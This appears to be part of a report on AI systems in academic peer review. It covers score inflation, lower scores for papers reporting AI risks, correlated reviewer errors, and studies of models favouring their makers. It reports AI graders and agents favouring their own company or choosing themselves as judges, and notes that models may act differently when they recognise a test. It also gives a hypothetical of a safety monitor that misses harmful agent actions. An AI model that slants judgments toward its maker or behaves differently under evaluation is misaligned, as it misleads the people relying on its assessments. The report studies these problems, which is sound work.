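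The two studies also tested different things. In *LLM-REVal*, AI systems wrote entire papers and reviewed them with no person involved, whereas the AI-assisted reviews at ICLR came from people who could accept, change or ignore the LLM's suggestions. Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers alone. On ICLR 2025 submissions, it was again more generous to the AI-assisted ones, by 0.63 points, but the difference disappeared when they used only accepted papers. Conference organisers therefore have little reason so far to fear strong favouritism if they let reviewers use AI, but more reason if they let AI score papers alone.

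Emi found that ICLR 2026 submissions with more AI text received lower scores, and presented this as the opposite of self-preference. But this doesn't show whether AI reviewers favor AI text, because Pangram classed only 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. The other reviewers may have disliked the AI-heavy papers, or those papers may have been worse.

### Leniency towards weak papers

At ICLR 2026, scores averaged 4.4 in the reviews that Pangram classed as fully AI-generated and 4.1 in the human ones. This does not prove that AI is biased towards high scores, because different people reviewed different papers. Generous reviewers may be more likely to use AI. Some people may also turn to AI when a paper is outside their field, and might have given it a cautious, middling score without it.

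Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same human-written paper and found that AI-assisted reviews still gave scores 0.24 points higher than human ones. Differences between papers therefore cannot explain the gap, but differences between reviewers who use AI and those who don't still could. The randomised trial at ICML found almost no difference in scores. Random assignment would have ruled out differences between reviewers, but the trial compared policies rather than actual AI use, and many reviewers ignored the policy they were assigned.

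Reviews written entirely by AI provide clearer evidence of inflated scores. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, almost all of GPT-4o's ratings were 6 or 7, whatever the quality of the paper. Its scores differed most from human scores on the papers that people rated worst. Baumann and colleagues found similar inflation in their sample of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, where the average score was 7.3 from a GPT reviewer, 6.1 from a Claude reviewer and 4.3 from people.

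Some models are no more lenient than human reviewers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three LLMs with human reviewers on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. The OpenAI and Claude models gave rejected papers and papers accepted as posters about the same scores as people did, but they gave lower scores than people to the papers chosen for talks, which are usually the best ones. All three models used a narrower range of scores than people, and none reproduced the gap between posters and talks in the human scores.

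The narrow range of scores may be harder to fix than the leniency. If a model adds one point to every score, a conference can raise its cut-off to compensate, but no cut-off can separate good papers from excellent ones if the model gave them the same score.

Cautious scores can also make a reviewer look more accurate than it is. *Style over Substance?* measured how close a reviewer's score came to the average score from a paper's other human reviewers, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882 and a human reviewer reached 0.835, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored slightly lower than the human. But a reviewer who gave every paper the same middling score could do well on this measure without helping the area chair see which papers were better. Claude's scores did distinguish between papers to some extent, since it ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected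 one 71% of the time.

Area chairs' use of AI may matter more than reviewers' use, because each area chair affects many decisions. Sharma and colleagues found signs of substantial AI help in 49% of the meta-reviews for ICLR 2025. Given the same reviewer scores, papers with an AI-assisted meta-review had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. For a paper with a 50% chance of acceptance, that would mean an increase to about 55%.

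The area chairs do not seem to have copied an LLM's decisions. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked for a decision on each, it recommended accepting 44, while the conference had accepted 107. The area chairs who used AI may have been more generous to begin with, or may have found AI more useful for writing up an acceptance than a rejection.

### Papers that report risks and failures

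Li and colleagues' AI reviewers kept rejecting some human-written papers even after five revisions. The researchers noticed that many of these papers showed that existing AI systems are biased, unsafe or easy to attack, instead of introducing a better method. Human reviewers had given these papers average scores between 4.5 and 6.5, and ICLR had accepted several of them.

Those papers could have been unusual, so Li and colleagues paired each paper about limitations or risks with a paper about a new method that had received the same score from human reviewers. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored the critical papers 0.475 points lower on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.313 points lower. Each gap is larger than the advantage the same model gave AI-written papers. A difference of half a point would decide many cases near a cut-off of 6.

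The wording of the abstract may be part of the reason. Human-written papers with more negative words in the abstract tended to get lower scores from AI reviewers. AI-written papers with more negative words tended to get higher scores, but their abstracts stayed upbeat however many negative words they contained. A paper that presents a failure as an exciting opportunity may therefore do better than one that simply reports the failure.

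Li and colleagues suspect that companies make models less receptive to bad news by rewarding positive responses in training, but they did not test this. Models might instead prefer papers that offer a solution, as some human reviewers do. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which LLMs expressed more positive attitudes than people towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Such attitudes could plausibly influence reviews of papers about AI's dangers, but survey answers are weak evidence of how a model would judge a paper.

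### How much four similar reviews are worth

Reviewers who rely on the same model can repeat its mistakes, so each extra review adds less information than it seems to.

Statistics gives a simple way to measure the loss. Suppose there are n reviews, and each score equals the paper's true quality plus an error. All the errors have the same variance, σ², which measures how large they typically are. Any two errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The variance of the average score is then:

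variance of the average = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The average of m fully independent reviews has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviews that would be just as informative:

m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Four reviews with a correlation of 0.5 give the area chair no more information than 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6 independent reviews would.

| Number of reviews | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
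|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand reviews could not be worth more than two independent ones.

A correlation of 0.5 between different AI reviewers' scores is close to what researchers have measured. Baumann and colleagues found 0.49 and cite an earlier result of 0.48. Human reviewers' scores are much less correlated, at 0.18 in the *DeepInstructor* analysis.

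The formula requires the correlation between reviewers' errors, but two reviewers can also agree because they both recognise a good paper. AI and human scores correlated at only 0.15, which allows a rough correction. If people agree with one another only because they recognise real quality, AI reviewers' ability to recognise it would account for about 0.15² / 0.18 = 0.125 of the 0.49 correlation between them. The correlation between their errors would then be (0.49 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125), or about 0.42, and four AI reviews would be worth 1.8 independent ones. The AI figures come from only 60 papers, but they are consistent with Mueller's finding that eight AI reviewers scored papers only as well as two or three people.

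Most papers at a large conference do not have four AI-generated reviews, so the loss is usually smaller. ChatGPT made up 53.1% of the tools named in the survey by Kim and colleagues. If all four of a paper's reviewers used AI and chose ChatGPT at that rate, there would be a 73% chance that at least two of them used it. But most reviewers who use an LLM ask it to polish their text or explain the paper, which should make their verdicts converge much less than asking it for weaknesses would.

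Suppose two of the four reviewers let ChatGPT judge the paper, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5, while the other two work alone. The four reviews are then worth 3.2 independent ones. That loss is tolerable for one paper, but the area chair doesn't know which two reviews to count almost as one.

The more serious danger affects the whole conference. Baumann and colleagues point out that human biases differ from person to person and partly cancel out, while copies of a model share the same biases. A professor who wrongly believes that a method never works may harm a handful of papers, but a popular model that has learned the same mistake could count against every paper that uses the method. Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers into giving higher scores, and what works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others.

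### Papers about the reviewer's own maker

The companies that sell the leading chatbots also submit papers to AI conferences, and other researchers submit papers that expose faults in those companies' products. A reviewer might therefore ask ChatGPT to assess a paper by OpenAI, or one that shows how to make ChatGPT misbehave. Conferences try not to assign papers to people with close ties to the authors, but they have no similar rule for a reviewer's chatbot. An AI company could influence a review without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it, unlike a drug company that hired ghostwriters.

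Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether AI reviewers are lenient towards papers by the companies that made them or harsh on papers that criticise those companies. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked questions such as how the story reflected on the company. Other models then rated how favourable each answer was.

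Finke and Casper measured partiality, which is how much more favourably a company's models respond when a story concerns that company. They adjusted for how bad each company's scandals were and how critical each model was in general. Partiality would be 1 if the models always gave their own company the most favourable answer possible and other companies the least favourable.

| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
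|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | -0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | -0.003 | -0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | -0.011 | -0.025 to 0.002 |

Models from four companies favored their makers, and models from the other three showed no clear sign of doing so. One of the most extreme answers came from xAI's Grok 4.3, in a discussion of a report that Grok had consulted Elon Musk's posts before answering a question about Israel and Gaza. Grok 4.3 advised the user to change nothing and praised xAI's transparency and speed.

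For Anthropic and OpenAI, the effect was too small for a user to notice in a single conversation. At all four companies, the newest model was the least partial. That could be progress, but Finke and Casper warn that newer models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested and behaving differently.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to peer review, in which AI agents graded written answers. One LLM had produced all the answers, but the researchers labelled them as the work of different models. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, gave higher grades to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to answers labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's agent, Codex, favoured the GPT-4o label on one of two sets of answers. The agents mostly did not indicate that the labels had influenced them. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but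 not in Codex.

*The Quiet Bundling* describes an experiment that found no such bias. Claude Code and Codex graded 25 pieces of code with random labels, and neither gave meaningfully higher grades to code attributed to its own company. Labels may influence grades for code less than grades for essays, because code either runs or it doesn't. If so, judgments of a paper's originality and importance would be more open to bias than judgments of whether a calculation is correct.

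The agents in *The Quiet Bundling* did favour their own companies in another way. When the researchers asked them to design a system for judging something important, such as a patent application, they nearly always chose their own model as the judge. When the request recommended a competitor, Claude Opus 4.6 still chose itself in 92% of runs inside Anthropic's coding tool, but in only 7% without the tool. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) also found that models writing code favour their own companies' products, and that the bias is stronger when they work as agents.

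A model's bias towards itself seems to depend on what it is told about its identity. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told one LLM that it was another, and it then favoured the assigned identity. A company's chatbot usually has instructions that include its name and maker, so a conference that tests the model without them may miss a bias in the version that reviewers use.

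Double-blind review offers only partial protection. It hides who wrote a paper, which helps because AI reviewers respond to prestige. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine LLMs review 252 ICLR papers under the names of different universities. All nine favoured papers attributed to highly ranked universities. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave accepted papers a higher score under the stronger university in 25.2% of comparisons, a lower score in 7.4%, and the same score in the rest. But double-blind review cannot hide which AI system a paper criticises, because a paper that reports a flaw in Claude has to name Claude.

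A similar swap could test whether AI reviewers are lenient towards their makers. Researchers could take papers that report a safety flaw in a model and make two versions of each, one attributing the flaw to a GPT model and the other to Claude. A GPT reviewer and a Claude reviewer would score both. If each gave a lower score to the version that reported a flaw in its own maker's model, bias in favour of their makers would be the likely explanation. If both gave a lower score to the same version, they might find it less believable. The papers would have to be new, so that neither model had seen the originals in training.

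### When a safety result is wrong

If a conference accepts a paper that overstates how well a program recognises birds, other researchers may waste a few weeks before they notice. A false claim about safety could do more damage, because a company may act on it by removing another safeguard.

Suppose a paper reports that an automated monitor catches 99% of an AI agent's attempts to do something harmful. The test used only attempts that resembled the monitor's training examples, and the reviewers do not notice. A company reads the paper, adopts the monitor and stops having people check the agent's work. In real use, the monitor catches 80%, so out of 1,000 harmful attempts, 200 succeed instead of the 10 the company expected.

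A lenient reviewer makes such a mistake more likely, and the lower scores for papers about failures could increase the risk further. If both tendencies apply to safety research, a conference that relied on AI reviewers would accept too many reassuring papers and too few alarming ones. This is conjecture, because nobody has compared how AI and human reviewers treat reassuring and alarming safety papers of equal quality. Companies also don't wait for conferences before they use a method, so peer review is only one of several places where someone could catch the error.

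AI systems already help measure things that matter for safety. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People who worry about AI systems improving themselves have good reason to follow that number, but it depends on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

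The 26% estimate is too high if those models overrate Claude's contributions, and too low if they underrate them. The increase is harder to dismiss, because a constant bias could not turn a flat trend into growth from under 1% to 26%. People outside the company could check the estimate by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

An October 2026 review by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, shows what independent human reviewers can add. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the claim was correct.

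METR agreed with the report's conclusion mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The reassurance from limited abilities will disappear as models improve. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reviewer who scored only the conclusion might have marked it correct and missed METR's reasoning and doubts.

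METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. No reviewer, human or AI, could have learned that from the published report. METR's review therefore differs from an AI review partly in access and independence. An AI system from another company might have raised some of the same objections if given the same documents.

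### Errors that AI reviewers catch

Human reviewers miss many errors, and an AI reviewer can find some of them even if it is biased. In the experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews found the planted flaw, while the AAAI system caught 63.9% of the errors planted in its test. The two tests used different papers and different errors, so they do not show how much better the AI was.

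The weak correlation between AI and human scores suggests that an AI review can add information that another human review would not. Suppose that human reviewers together catch 40% of a paper's serious errors and an AI system catches 64%. If the AI is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the human reviewers caught it, it will miss 36% of the 60% that they missed, or about 22% of all the serious errors. Together they would catch about 78%. The benefit would be smaller if both miss the hardest errors.

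Baumann and colleagues cite false-alarm rates as high as 35% for current error-detection tools and think this is too high for tools that influence reviewers. Whether it is too high depends on how easy the alarms are to check. If 7 of every 20 alarms are false, an area chair who checks all 20 still finds 13 real errors. That is a good use of time if each alarm concerns a number in a table, but not if each concerns a ten-page proof.

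AI comments can also help authors before they share a paper. Li and colleagues had an LLM revise papers in response to AI reviews, then examined 174 criticisms that the LLM could have addressed by changing the text. The revisions addressed 81 of them (47%).

Safety papers could benefit from AI review more than most, because their mistakes are often ones that software can check for. An AI reviewer can check whether the test examples also appear in the training data, whether the reported percentages match the counts, and whether the code does what the paper describes. Anyone can then verify the errors it reports, so it hardly matters which company made the reviewer or whether it is biased for or against AI-written prose.

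Bias is much harder to detect when an AI reviewer reports no flaws. If a model overlooks a flaw in its maker's safety claim, the area chair has no criticism to check, and the review looks the same as one of a sound paper. Adding a second model from a competing company would help with bias toward the maker, but less with mistakes that both models share. The absence of reported flaws from several AI reviewers is therefore still weak evidence that a safety result is right.
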